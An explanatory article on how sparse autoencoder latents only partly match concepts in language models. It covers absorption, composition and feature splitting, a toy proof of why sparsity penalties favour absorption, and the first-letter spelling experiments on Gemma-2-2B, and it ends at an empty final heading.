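# Partial matches between concepts and sparse autoencoder latents: absorption, composition and how to score them

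## What is a partial match between a concept and a latent?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers use to describe what happens inside a larger one, usually a language model. A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer computes a vector of numbers, called activations, for each token. The individual positions in that vector, called neurons, are hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A common hypothesis is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons by giving each concept a direction in the vector space instead of its own neuron. Researchers use SAEs to look for those directions. An SAE breaks each activation vector into a few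 active units from a large set, and researchers hope that each unit, called a latent, stands for something a person can name.

A latent is often only a partial match for a nameable concept, meaning that it activates on some of the inputs where the concept is present but not on the rest. Partial matches make it harder to say how many concepts on a list a given SAE has captured.

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

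The encoder turns an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ into a vector of latent activations $\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})$, and the decoder turns those back into an approximation of $\mathbf{x}$:

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\mathbf{W}^{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}^{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}}$$

The matrices $\mathbf{W}$ hold learned weights and the vectors $\mathbf{b}$ learned offsets. The nonlinearity $\sigma$ has no negative outputs and is usually ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. A latent fires on an input when its entry in $\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})$ is above zero. Each latent's column in $\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}$ is its decoder direction. The reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the sum of the decoder directions of all firing latents, each scaled by how strongly its latent fires, plus the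 decoder offset. Absorption depends on the encoder and decoder having separate weights, because the inputs on which a latent fires and its decoder direction then need not belong to the same concept.

Training adjusts the weights to make a loss small. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give its general form, which apart from an auxiliary term in some designs is

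$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\mathcal{S}(\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}))$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The function $\mathcal{S}$ penalises activity among the latents, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between the two. A common penalty is the L1 norm, which for non-negative activations is their sum. TopK SAEs replace the penalty with a hard limit, keeping only the K largest latent activations on each input and setting the rest to zero. L0 is the average number of latents active on an input. The full set of latents is called the dictionary, and the number of latents in it is its width. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with widths from 512 to 131,072 on a layer of 512 neurons.

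The training loss doesn't refer to concepts, so researchers have to determine after training whether any latent corresponds to "Arabic script" or "starts with S".

### Checking a dictionary against a list of concepts

One approach is to list the concepts first and then search the dictionary for each one. Board games suit this well because a program can label every position without error. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) uses language models that learned chess and Othello from transcripts of moves, and checks their SAEs for facts about the board, such as "there is a knight on f3". Twelve kinds of piece on 64 squares give 768 such concepts for chess alone. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to image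 models, using attributes that human annotators have marked, such as the pattern on a bird's belly.

In both studies each latent becomes a yes-or-no classifier. Klotz and colleagues read any activation above zero as a yes. Karvonen and colleagues try cut-offs from zero up to 90% of the latent's maximum activation and keep the best one. They then compare the latent's answers with the labels, using two proportions and their average:

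- Precision is the share of the latent's firings where the concept is present.
- Recall is the share of the inputs with the concept on which the latent fires.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$, which is low whenever either of them is low.

Suppose that 100 tokens in a sample start with S, and that a latent fires on 80 tokens, 76 of which start with S. Its precision is 76/80, or 0.95, its recall is 76/100, or 0.76, and its F1 is about 0.84. Some of the literature uses other names for precision and recall. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) use "specificity" for precision, the chance that the concept is present given that the latent fires, and "sensitivity" for recall, the chance that the latent fires given that the concept is present. "Specificity" has a different meaning in medical testing.

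An inactive latent does not prove that the SAE failed, since the language model may never have represented the concept on that input. To check, researchers train a linear probe, a simple classifier fitted to the model's activations and the concept labels, typically by logistic regression. If the probe correctly classifies "short" as starting with S but the latent does not activate, the information was in the activations and the latent failed to respond to it. Karvonen and colleagues trained their SAEs at a layer where linear probes accurately classify a variety of board properties, so a property missing from the dictionary there is evidence of a failure in the SAE. Because the probe is trained on labels and the SAE is not, the probe makes more sense as a reference point than as a competitor. The probe also does not show whether the model uses the information, a limit that *A is for Absorption*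 (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) states explicitly.

Chanin and colleagues also use a variant, the k-sparse probe. It selects the k latents that together classify the concept best and fits a classifier on those alone. With k = 1, it picks out the main latent for a concept, such as the one an investigator would naturally label "starts with S".

### Absorbed and composed latents

If one concept is present whenever another is, Chanin and colleagues call the first the parent and the second the child. The word "short" is a child of "starts with S", and a comma is a child of "punctuation mark". Without absorption, two latents would fire on the token "short", one for the initial letter and one for the word, each writing its own direction. In absorption, the main latent for "starts with S" fires on S-words in general but not on "short". Only the "short" latent fires there, and its decoder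 direction includes the "starts with S" direction as well as its own. The reconstruction is the same because the absorbing latent now carries the parent's information. Chanin and colleagues found this pair in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) give a similar example in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, in which a latent for female names becomes one for all female names except "Lily".

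Composition combines concepts that do not imply each other. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colours (red, green, blue) and three shapes (circle, square, triangle). A small dictionary might have six latents, one per colour and one per shape, and would use two of them to represent "blue square". A larger dictionary might have nine, one for each coloured shape, and would use one for "blue square" but have no latent for "blue".

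A coverage check starts from a broad concept and looks for latents that match it. For "starts with S", it finds the "short" latent, which fires only on S-words but misses nearly all of them. For "blue", it finds the "blue square" latent, which fires only on blue shapes but misses blue circles and blue triangles. Both latents have high precision and low recall, so these numbers alone can't distinguish the two cases. Karvonen and colleagues found the same pattern in chess, where a latent for a common configuration of pieces has high precision for several single-piece facts but not necessarily high recall for any of them.

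In absorption, one concept implies the other, as "short" implies an initial S. Composition combines concepts that don't imply each other, such as "blue" and "square", since things are often one without being the other. (A blue square is always blue, but the pair to compare is "blue" and "square", not "blue square" and "blue".) This difference affects what else the dictionary contains. After absorption, there is still a main latent for the parent concept, but it fails to fire on some instances of that concept. After composition, there may be no general latent for either part.

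Whether a latent counts as composed also depends on the list. If "blue square" were on the list, the same latent would match it fully, and separate latents for "blue" and "square" would each match it only partially. Klotz and colleagues mention a case like this, where the annotated attribute is "striped belly" and the dictionary has one latent for stripes and another for the belly region.

### How feature splitting differs

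In feature splitting, several narrower latents together cover one concept. Chanin and colleagues found an example in an SAE on the first layer of Gemma-2-2B, where two latents line up with the probe for "starts with L". One fires on tokens with a lower-case l and the other on tokens with an upper-case L, so each alone has limited recall. Chanin and colleagues detect splitting with k-sparse probes, counting a split when one more latent raises F1 by more than 0.03. F1 jumps between k = 1 and k = 2 for L but stays roughly flat for N, which has no such split. They regard splits like this as not necessarily a problem, since both latents are easy to find and some users may prefer the finer distinction.

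Bussmann and colleagues are more concerned about splitting. If "punctuation mark" splits into commas, full stops and question marks, the broad concept is missing from the dictionary even though the language model might use it. A coverage check can still recover the concept from a clean split easily, by pooling the pieces. Pooling can in principle repair absorption too, but only after someone finds every absorbing latent, and the words that the main latent misses seem arbitrary. Composed latents raise a different problem. Pooling "blue square", "blue circle" and "blue triangle" recovers "blue" completely, just as pooling does for a split, but the check for "square" will use the "blue square" latent again.

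| Latent | Fires on | Concept on the list | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split latent | tokens with lower-case l | starts with L | high | limited; its upper-case partner supplies the rest |
| Main latent with an absorbed child | S-words other than "short" | starts with S | high | high, with a gap at "short" |
| Absorbing latent | "short" | starts with S | high | very low |
| Composed latent | blue squares | blue | high | low; no blue circles or triangles |

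### Why the top examples do not show the gap

Researchers commonly interpret a latent by reading the inputs on which it fires most strongly. If these are all S-words, "starts with S" seems the obvious label. Reading top examples tests precision but provides no information about recall, because an input that has the concept but doesn't activate the latent can't appear among them, however many are read. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that under absorption, the top examples can stay precise while other inputs with the concept, which are hidden false negatives, get no activation at all.

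Finding the gap requires labels that do not depend on the latent. Bricken and colleagues had such labels for a latent that responds to Arabic script, because the script occupies known Unicode blocks. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fired, and 98% of those on which it fired strongly. Judged only by its top examples, the latent would have looked like a nearly perfect detector. Yet in a random sample of text, it failed to fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and another Arabic-script latent fired on exactly those instances. The pattern resembles absorption, which Chanin and colleagues named a year later.

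Recall gets less attention than precision mainly because measuring it requires knowing where a concept, possibly a vague one, occurs across a large body of text. Most concepts have no simple marker, such as a Unicode block, that identifies those places. Anthropic's interpretability team had Claude rate 160,000 snippets for relevance to each of four concepts, but even that did not turn up enough relevant text for the Golden Gate Bridge. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) instead uses language models to write new text with the same semantic properties as the examples that activate a latent.

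### What a yes-or-no count has to decide

A coverage figure that counts concepts as present or absent needs a cut-off. *Tree SAE* (2026), for instance, treats a latent as representing a first-letter concept if its F1 on that concept exceeds 0.4. If a latent is never wrong when it fires, its precision is 1 and F1 reduces to $2R/(1+R)$, where $R$ is recall, so it passes with any recall above one quarter. A "starts with S" latent that misses "short" and a few dozen other words passes easily, and the count does not reflect the words it misses.

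Composed latents can also pass the 0.4 rule. Suppose the nine coloured shapes of Leask and colleagues are equally common. The "blue square" latent then fires on a third of blue inputs and a third of squares, for an F1 of 0.5 on each. By the rule, the nine-latent dictionary would contain all three colours and all three shapes, without a dedicated latent for any of them. The result also depends on how many colours and shapes there are. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, a blog post, describes an earlier example by Chris Olah of Anthropic that has five colours and three shapes. If all fifteen pairs are equally common, a "green circle" latent fires on a third of green inputs but only a fifth of circles, so its F1 is 0.5 for the colour and 0.33 for the shape. By the rule, this latent would show that the dictionary contains "green" but lacks "circle", even though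 it relates to both concepts in the same way.

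## Why does a latent fall silent when a more specific one fires?

Absorption lowers the sparsity penalty. If the "short" latent already writes the "starts with S" direction, firing the main latent as well adds to the penalty without improving the reconstruction. Chanin and colleagues prove this for one parent concept and one child, and they train small SAEs on artificial data, where absorption appears as the proof suggests. Both results need only a concept that implies another and a training loss that penalizes latent activity, so neither is specific to spelling.

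### One parent and one child

The proof treats each concept as a direction of length 1, at right angles to all the others. An activation vector is the sum of the directions of the concepts present. Call the parent's direction $f_1$ and the child's $f_2$. Since the child never occurs without the parent, an input can contain the parent alone (with probability $p_{10}$), both concepts ($p_{11}$) or neither. The SAE has one latent for each concept, a ReLU and no offsets. Its weights depend on a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1:

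| | Encoder | Decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Main latent (parent) | $f_1 - \delta f_2$ | $f_1$ |
| Child's latent | $f_2$ | $f_2 + \delta f_1$ |

At $\delta = 0$, each latent's encoder and decoder use only the direction of its own concept. At $\delta = 1$, absorption is complete, and the main latent's encoder subtracts the whole child direction while the child's decoder contains the whole parent direction.

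A latent's activation here is the dot product of its encoder with the input, and each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself and 0 with the other. On an input with the parent alone, the main latent therefore fires at 1, the child's latent stays at 0, and the reconstruction is $f_1$, which is correct. On an input with both, the activations are

$$z_1 = (f_1 - \delta f_2)\cdot(f_1 + f_2) = 1 - \delta, \qquad z_2 = f_2\cdot(f_1 + f_2) = 1$$

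and the reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta)\,f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2$$

This is also correct for every $\delta$, because as $\delta$ grows, the main latent supplies less of the parent direction and the child's latent makes up exactly the difference. On an input with neither concept, both latents are zero. The reconstruction error is therefore zero for every $\delta$, and only the sparsity penalty can distinguish between values of $\delta$.

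The activations sum to 1 for the parent alone and $2 - \delta$ for the two together, so the average L1 cost is

$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}$$

The average sparsity penalty, before weighting by $\lambda$, falls steadily from $2p_{11} + p_{10}$ without absorption to $p_{11} + p_{10}$ with full absorption. For example, if the parent is present in 25% of inputs and the child in 5%, the penalty falls from 0.30 to 0.25. Reconstruction is perfect throughout, so any positive $\lambda$, however small, favours absorption.

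The argument depends on the child feature $f_2$ never occurring without its parent $f_1$. If $f_2$ occurred alone, the child's latent would still add $f_2 + \delta f_1$ to the reconstruction, and the $\delta f_1$ would be an error. This can't happen with "short" and "starts with S", because the word "short" always starts with S.

### Fixed decoder lengths and other penalties

The saving would often be smaller in practice than in the proof, which assumes that the child's decoder can get longer as $\delta$ grows, reaching a length of about 1.41 at full absorption. Longer decoders reduce an L1 penalty because the activations can shrink to compensate, so many SAEs hold every decoder direction at length 1.

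The result survives that constraint. Chanin and colleagues do not make this calculation, but it is short. Dividing the child's decoder by its length, $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, means that its activation has to grow by the same factor. The cost on an input with both concepts becomes

$$(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$$

which falls from 2 at $\delta = 0$ to about 1.41 at $\delta = 1$. The saving is 0.59 instead of 1. It also gets smaller along the way: the first small increase in $\delta$ saves at a rate of 1 per unit, and the last at a rate of only about 0.29.

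The value 1.41 is also the length of the vector $f_1 + f_2$, and no dictionary can represent that vector with a smaller sum of activations. If latents with decoders of length 1 add up to a given vector, with no decoder offset, their activations must sum to at least that vector's length. Full absorption reaches this minimum on inputs with both concepts and on inputs with the parent alone. A parent and its child produce only two different non-zero inputs, so two latents are enough to give each input its own latent. Two concepts that can each occur alone produce three, so giving the combination its own latent would take a third latent, as with "blue square".

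Unlike L1, a penalty that counts active latents does not fall with partial absorption. On an input with both concepts, two latents fire for any $\delta$ below 1, and only one fires at $\delta = 1$. Full absorption therefore lowers the count by one on every input with the child.

### What small trained SAEs do

The proof compares possible weights without training an SAE. To see which weights training produces, Chanin and colleagues built artificial data from four concepts, each with its own direction in a 50-dimensional space, at right angles to the others. Every concept had strength 1.0 when present. Concept 0 was present in 25% of inputs and each of the others in 5%. They trained an SAE with four latents on 100 million of these inputs, with an L1 coefficient of 0.00003.

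When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly, with one latent for each. Concept 1 was then made to occur only when concept 0 did, with its overall rate kept at 5% and nothing else changed. The latent for concept 0 still added the right direction to the reconstruction when it fired, but it no longer fired when concept 1 was present. The latent for concept 1 now added the sum of both directions. Concepts 2 and 3, which were still independent, kept clean latents.

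This setting rules out several other explanations. The SAE had as many latents as there were concepts, so it didn't have to merge any. The directions did not overlap, and the clean solution would have reconstructed every input exactly. Co-occurrence alone is also not enough to cause absorption. In the independent data, concepts 0 and 1 appeared together in about 1.25% of inputs, but concept 1 appeared without concept 0 in another 3.75%, and absorption would have caused errors on all of those.

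After training, the main latent's decoder matches the parent direction perfectly, and the fault is only in its encoder. Comparing decoder directions with a known concept direction would therefore show an excellent match and not reveal the fault. Forcing the encoder and decoder to share weights would rule out this arrangement, and is one of several remedies researchers have tried.

Absorption also appears without an L1 penalty. For this test Chanin and colleagues used a batch TopK SAE, which keeps the $k \times B$ largest activations across a batch of $B$ inputs, so that $k$ latents fire per input on average. There were twelve concepts. Ten of them occurred independently, each in 15% of inputs; the parent occurred in 40%, and the child in 60% of the inputs that had the parent. With $k = 2$, the parent and child latents showed a clear absorption pattern. (A figure caption gives $k$ as 12, but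 that would leave room for every concept at once.)

According to the paper, absorption frees some of the limited number of active latents, which the SAE can then use to improve reconstruction. The experiment's numbers are consistent with this. An input contains 2.14 concepts on average, slightly more than the limit of 2 active latents. If one latent covers both parent and child whenever the child is present, the average number of latents needed falls to 1.90, below the limit. A hard limit can therefore produce absorption just as a sparsity penalty can, but the benefit is lower reconstruction error rather than a smaller sparsity term.

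### Why the main latent sometimes fires weakly

Concepts in a language model probably vary in strength. Chanin and colleagues repeated the four-concept experiment with a variance of 0.1 in the parent's strength. In another version, they kept the strengths constant but let the child occur without the parent 5% of the time. Both versions produced partial absorption, in which the main latent still fires on some inputs with the child, but more weakly than it should.

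| Experiment | Parent strength | Child strength | Main latent | Child's latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent strength varies | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |
| Child occurs alone 5% of the time | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.05 |
| | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.95 |

In the first experiment, the parent has the same strength in the first two rows, but the main latent's activation drops from 1.00 to 0.22 when the child is present. As the parent weakens, the main latent's activation falls to 0.12, and then the latent stops firing.

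An absorbing latent writes the parent and child directions in a fixed ratio, so it can't vary the parent's strength independently of the child's. If the parent's strength does vary, the absorbing latent will sometimes write too little of the parent and sometimes too much. The main latent can add more of the parent when there is too little, but it can't subtract any because its activations are never negative. The best arrangement is then for the absorbing latent to write an amount of the parent that is rarely too much, and for the main latent to add the rest. This still incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than two fully separate latents.

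The formulas from the proof reproduce these numbers almost exactly, though the paper does not point this out. With decoders of length 1 and $\delta = 0.78$, the child's latent should fire at $\sqrt{1 + 0.78^2} \approx 1.27$, and the main latent at the parent's strength minus 0.78, or at zero if that is negative. For parent strengths of 1.00, 0.90 and 0.75, this gives the published values of 0.22, 0.12 and 0. The diminishing saving calculated above is also consistent with a $\delta$ of 0.78, since raising it to 1 would have saved little and would have caused errors whenever the parent was weaker than usual.

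In the second experiment, absorption still reduces the sparsity penalty on the 95% of child inputs where the parent is present, but on the other 5% the child's latent adds some of the parent direction even though the parent is absent. In the proof's setting, the penalty falls by $\lambda p_{11}\delta$ and the error rises by $p_{01}\delta^2$, where $p_{01}$ is the probability of the child alone. When $\delta$ is small, the added error is smaller than the reduction in the penalty, so a little absorption lowers the total loss. Whether a lot of absorption also lowers it depends on how rarely the child appears alone and how strong the penalty is. This extension of the proof is not in the paper, and it gives only the direction of the effect, not the amount that the experiment found. The measured activations of 0.67 and 1.05 correspond to a $\delta$ of about 0.33, which is much milder absorption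 than in the first experiment.

Absorption therefore doesn't require a strict hierarchy, although a strict one makes it much worse. When absorption is partial, measured recall also depends on the cut-off. The main latent's activation of 0.22 would count as a detection with a cut-off of zero, but as a miss with a cut-off of half the latent's maximum.

### What an optimal dictionary can contain

The proof compares only the weights within one family, and its closing line assumes that the SAE learns weights of this form. Within that family, it shows that the clean solution is unstable, because a small increase in $\delta$ always lowers the loss. It doesn't show that training ends at $\delta = 1$ or stays within the family. In the experiment with 95% co-occurrence, the weights evidently left the family slightly, since the child's latent fired at 1.05 with the parent and 0.95 without it, whereas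 the formulas would give the same value for both. The proof also assumes that concepts are at right angles to each other, which is an idealisation because a model that represents more concepts than it has dimensions can't keep them all at right angles.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) drops the assumptions of the special family and the right angles. It studies the usual loss, with an L1 penalty and decoders of length 1, but uses the best non-negative activations for each input instead of computing them with an encoder. It derives conditions that must hold at any local optimum, a solution that no small change can improve.

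For a pair of latents the main condition works as follows. Take latents A and B, whose decoder directions form an angle $\theta$. Rescale B's activation so that silence is $-1$ and its average is 0, and look only at the inputs where A is silent. The number $-\cos\theta$ must lie between the lowest and highest values that B takes on those inputs. (With more latents, the range becomes a convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains all the observed values.)

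Let A be a latent for "dog" and B a latent for "labrador". If B fires only when A does, then B is at $-1$ on every input where A doesn't fire. The range is then a single point, and the condition holds only if $\cos\theta = 1$, when the two directions are identical. Two latents with different directions therefore can't form a strict hierarchy at an optimum.

The step from the earlier proof gives some intuition for this. It reduces the dog latent's activation by a small fraction $\delta$ of the labrador latent's activation and adds $\delta$ times the dog direction to the labrador decoder, which leaves the reconstruction unchanged. This is possible because the dog latent is always active when the labrador latent is. For a small $\delta$, the L1 penalty changes by about $-\delta(1-\cos\theta)$ times the labrador latent's activation, so it falls at every angle except zero. Among directions that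 don't oppose each other, it falls most at right angles, where $\cos\theta$ is 0.

Dorrell describes two alternatives to the unstable arrangement. In splitting, the dictionary has a latent for each breed and none for dogs in general. In absorption, it keeps a latent that seems to stand for "dog" but fires only for dogs that no other latent covers. In both cases the latents become mutually exclusive categories, which are easy to stabilise according to the theory. On this account, absorption is a form of splitting in which one category is "none of the others".

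The condition also implies that absorption can't be partial on every child input. At an optimum, the specific latent must fire on at least some inputs where the main latent is completely silent. The toy SAE with a varying parent is consistent with this, since its main latent reached zero when the parent's strength fell to 0.75. If a concept has a strict child with its own latent, a dictionary that optimises this loss must therefore contain some misses, though the theory doesn't predict how many.

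These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so they don't predict whether a given hierarchy will split or absorb. Whenever two latents with different directions fire on an input, one latent pointing straight at that input could reconstruct it equally well with a lower L1 penalty. With enough latents, the loss therefore favours a separate latent for each ray, meaning each direction from the decoder offset in which inputs lie. Widening the dictionary thus gives finer categories rather than a stable hierarchy of broad and narrow ones. The same reasoning applies to conjunctions such as "blue square".

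A dictionary may instead be too narrow to include the child. Dorrell shows that if it has a dog latent but no labrador latent, the dog latent's direction must include some of the labrador direction, even if the two concepts are at right angles in the model. The amount grows with the sparsity penalty. The dog latent may fire on the right inputs but write a direction that isn't purely "dog". This resembles feature hedging, in which an SAE with too few latents mixes correlated concepts.

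Dorrell tested the main condition on an SAE for GPT2-small. Among 3,700 sufficiently active latents, or about 14 million pairs, he found no violations on English Wikipedia or on the kind of web text the SAE was trained on. He did find violations on French and German Wikipedia, on code, and on activations from other layers of the model. In one violating pair on French text, a latent for French loan words fired widely, and a grammatical latent for words like "as" fired only when the first one did.

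The clean result on the training text agrees with the theory, but the test is lenient because a rarely active latent usually needs only one input where it fires alone to satisfy the pairwise condition. The toy SAE with 95% co-occurrence would pass despite its partial absorption. A pass shows that no latent fires strictly within another, not that the general latent fires wherever its concept is present. The violations on unfamiliar text show that the test can fail, and they suggest that the pattern of gaps depends on the text. Recall measured on one kind of text may therefore not carry over to another.

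### A threshold for something else called absorption

*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) derives an exact threshold for absorption, but uses the word to mean that child concepts collapse into a shared parent direction. For example, a dictionary might represent apples, bananas and pears with one "fruit" direction and no separate latents. A coverage check would then find "fruit" but miss "apple". In absorption as Chanin and colleagues use the term, the dictionary still has an apple latent, but the fruit latent doesn't fire on apples. A coverage check would then find both "apple" and a "fruit" latent with gaps.

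The derivation compares two ways to represent an input on which $k$ children are active. Each child is the parent direction plus a part of its own, of size $\alpha$. The penalty is $\lambda$ for each active latent. Using one latent per child gives a perfect reconstruction at a cost of $\lambda k$. Using only the parent costs $\lambda$ for the single latent, plus an error of $\alpha^2 k$ for the missing parts. The parent alone is cheaper when

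$$\lambda \geq \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

The threshold is $2\alpha^2$ with two active children and approaches $\alpha^2$ as the number of active children grows. With one active child, using the parent alone never gives a lower loss. Unlike the change in the earlier proof, using the parent alone worsens the reconstruction, so it lowers the loss only when the penalty is strong enough.

Zhang and colleagues state in an appendix that their theorem does not predict the skipped inputs that Chanin and colleagues measure. The theorem also leaves out mixed dictionaries, which keep a parent latent alongside some latents for the children's own parts. TopK SAEs trained on artificial data crossed over within one step of the predicted budget in 12 of 16 settings, and the four exceptions had mixed dictionaries. On a real model, Pythia-160m, their preregistered measure failed, with a correlation of +0.41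 where they had required −0.6 or lower. They then developed a different measure, based on decoder directions, which gave −0.61 and −0.91 at two layers on held-out word families. Those correlations concern how a dictionary divides its directions between a family and its members, not how often a "fruit" latent stays silent on apples.

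## What did the first-letter spelling studies find?

To find absorption in a real language model, researchers need reliable labels and evidence that the model represents the concept even when the latent doesn't activate. Chanin and colleagues used the first letters of words, which provide both, to test hundreds of SAEs. They found that no SAE's latents classified first letters as well as linear probes did. In one case, they found that a first-letter latent failed to activate on the word "short" because a more specific latent supplied the letter information instead.

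### Why the studies use spelling

Chanin and colleagues point out that a program can read the first letter off any token, so every token in the vocabulary has a known label. Unlike a concept such as "sarcastic", a first letter has no borderline cases, and researchers don't need to search a large body of text for examples. The task also supplies many parent and child pairs, because every word implies its first letter.

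A language model receives each token as an index number, without the letters, so it can name a token's first letter only if it has learned that letter from text. Given ten solved examples and a new token, Gemma-2-2B named the first letter with high accuracy whatever the token's length, although it spelled out whole tokens less accurately as they got longer. Because the model can name first letters, researchers can switch off a latent and see whether the answer changes.

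### How Chanin and colleagues set up the test

Most of the study uses the base version of Gemma-2-2B, which has no chat training. The SAEs come from Gemma Scope, a public collection that Google DeepMind trained on the same model. Their input is the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output. The collection covers all 26 layers, numbered 0 to 25, at a range of L0 values. Chanin and colleagues tested the full set at two widths, about 16,000 and 65,000 latents (16k and 65k).

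Every prompt repeats the template "{token} has the first letter: {letter}". One example completes it for "tartan" and "mirth", then ends with "dog has the first letter:", which the model should continue with D. The tokens contain only English letters, sometimes with a leading space. Chanin and colleagues took the activations at the word being spelled, "dog" in this example, and not at the final colon, where the model answers. They trained the probes on 80% of the tokens and evaluated both probes and latents on the other 20%.

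For each of the 26 letters, they then chose the latent whose encoder direction had the highest cosine similarity to the letter's probe. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. For each letter, one latent, or at most a couple, clearly stood out from the rest. As a check, they also chose latents by sparse probing with k = 1, and the results were nearly identical. A poor choice of latent is therefore unlikely to explain low scores.

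### Precision and recall across the dictionaries

No SAE matched the probes, and how the latents fell short depended heavily on L0. Latents in sparse (low-L0) dictionaries tended to have high precision and low recall, while those in dense dictionaries tended to have the reverse. Average F1 across letters was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in layers 0 to 12, and about 50 to 100 in layers 13 to 25.

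A single F1 score can hide this difference. A latent with a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.55 has an F1 of about 0.70, and so does one with a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.95. The first misses 45% of the words it should fire on, while 45% of the second one's firings are false positives. The first would probably look better to someone reading only top examples.

Chanin and colleagues warn against using the averages to choose an "optimal" L0, because the best value differs by letter. Some letters do best at an L0 of around 30 to 50, whereas infrequent letters such as Z have their best F1 at the lowest L0 tested. L0 is a property of the whole dictionary, so nobody can tune it for each letter separately. Changing it could move some concepts on a list above a cut-off and others below it, even at the same width.

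One objection is that an SAE shouldn't be judged against a probe trained on the labels. In an earlier version of the paper, Chanin and colleagues reply that a latent is interpretable only if it behaves as someone would expect after inspecting its activations. These latents look like first-letter detectors, so testing them as such is reasonable. This reply is convincing when a latent misses an obvious S-word, but it explains the average gap less well, because a classifier trained without labels could fall somewhat short of a probe for many reasons besides absorption.

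### The word "short"

The clearest case is latent 6510 in the layer 3 SAE with 16k latents and an L0 of 59. It appears to detect "starts with S" and has an F1 of 0.81, about twice the cut-off used in *Tree SAE*. In a sample prompt with several S-words, it fired on all of them except "short", even though the probe can classify "short" correctly and the model can name its first letter.

Latent 1085 fired on "short" instead. It responds to variants of that word, including "SHORT". Its cosine similarity with the "starts with S" probe is only 0.12, about a fifth of the value for latent 6510, which must therefore be around 0.6. But latent 1085 also fires about five times as strongly. (The paper describes this as a comparison on "short", where latent 6510 is silent, so the activation of 6510 must come from other S-words.)

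The weaker alignment and the stronger activation roughly cancel. Take a latent with activation $z$ and decoder direction $\mathbf{d}$. If $\mathbf{d}$ and the probe direction $\mathbf{p}$ both have length 1 and form an angle $\theta$, the amount that the latent adds along the probe direction is

$$(z\,\mathbf{d})\cdot\mathbf{p} = z\cos\theta$$

Setting the usual activation of latent 6510 to 1 gives these approximate values:

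| | Activation | Cosine with the probe | Amount of the probe direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent 6510 on other S-words | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Latent 1085 on "short" | 5 | 0.12 | 0.6 |

The reconstruction of "short" therefore contains about as much of the "starts with S" direction as the reconstruction of another S-word, even though the main latent contributes nothing.

Latent 1085's output has a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe direction, so the part at right angles to the probe is $\sqrt{1-0.12^2} \approx 0.99$ times as long as the whole. In the toy SAEs, where parent and child had equal strength, a fully absorbing latent would have a cosine of about 0.71 with the parent. The much lower cosine here suggests that the first letter is a small part of what the model represents about "short".

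Latent 1085 could easily be overlooked when comparing decoder directions with the probe. Its cosine with the probe is well above chance, since two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude, but it is much smaller than the main latent's. Such low values are normal for absorption, and Chanin and colleagues put the cosines of most absorbing latents between 0.05 and 0.15.

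### Testing whether the model uses the absorbed direction

A matching amount of the probe direction doesn't prove that the model relies on it. To test this, Chanin and colleagues used ablation, which means setting one latent's activation to zero and letting the model continue from the altered reconstruction. They added the SAE's reconstruction error back in, so that inserting the SAE did not itself change the model's output. They then measured the model's preference for the correct letter as

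$$m = g[y] - \frac{1}{25}\sum_{l \neq y} g[l]$$

where $g$ holds the model's raw scores for the next token (its logits), $y$ is the correct letter and the sum runs over the 25 other letters.

Ablating latent 1085 on "short" had an effect of more than 6 on this measure, while every other latent had an effect well below 0.5. A drop of 6 in the score difference means that the probability of S, relative to the geometric mean probability of the other 25 letters, falls by a factor of about 400.

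Latent 1085 presumably also carries other information about "short", and the first ablation might have disrupted the answer by removing it. Chanin and colleagues therefore repeated the ablation after projecting the probe direction out of the latent, replacing $\mathbf{d}$ with $\mathbf{d} - (\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{p})\,\mathbf{p}$. This ablation removed only the part of $\mathbf{d}$ at right angles to the probe, which is 99% as long as $\mathbf{d}$ itself, and it had no significant effect. The small component along the probe direction was therefore responsible for the first ablation's effect.

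Together, the two ablations show that the model does represent the first letter of "short" and that part of the "short" latent's output affects the answer. The cosine similarity alone would not have supported either conclusion.

### Trying to change the first letter

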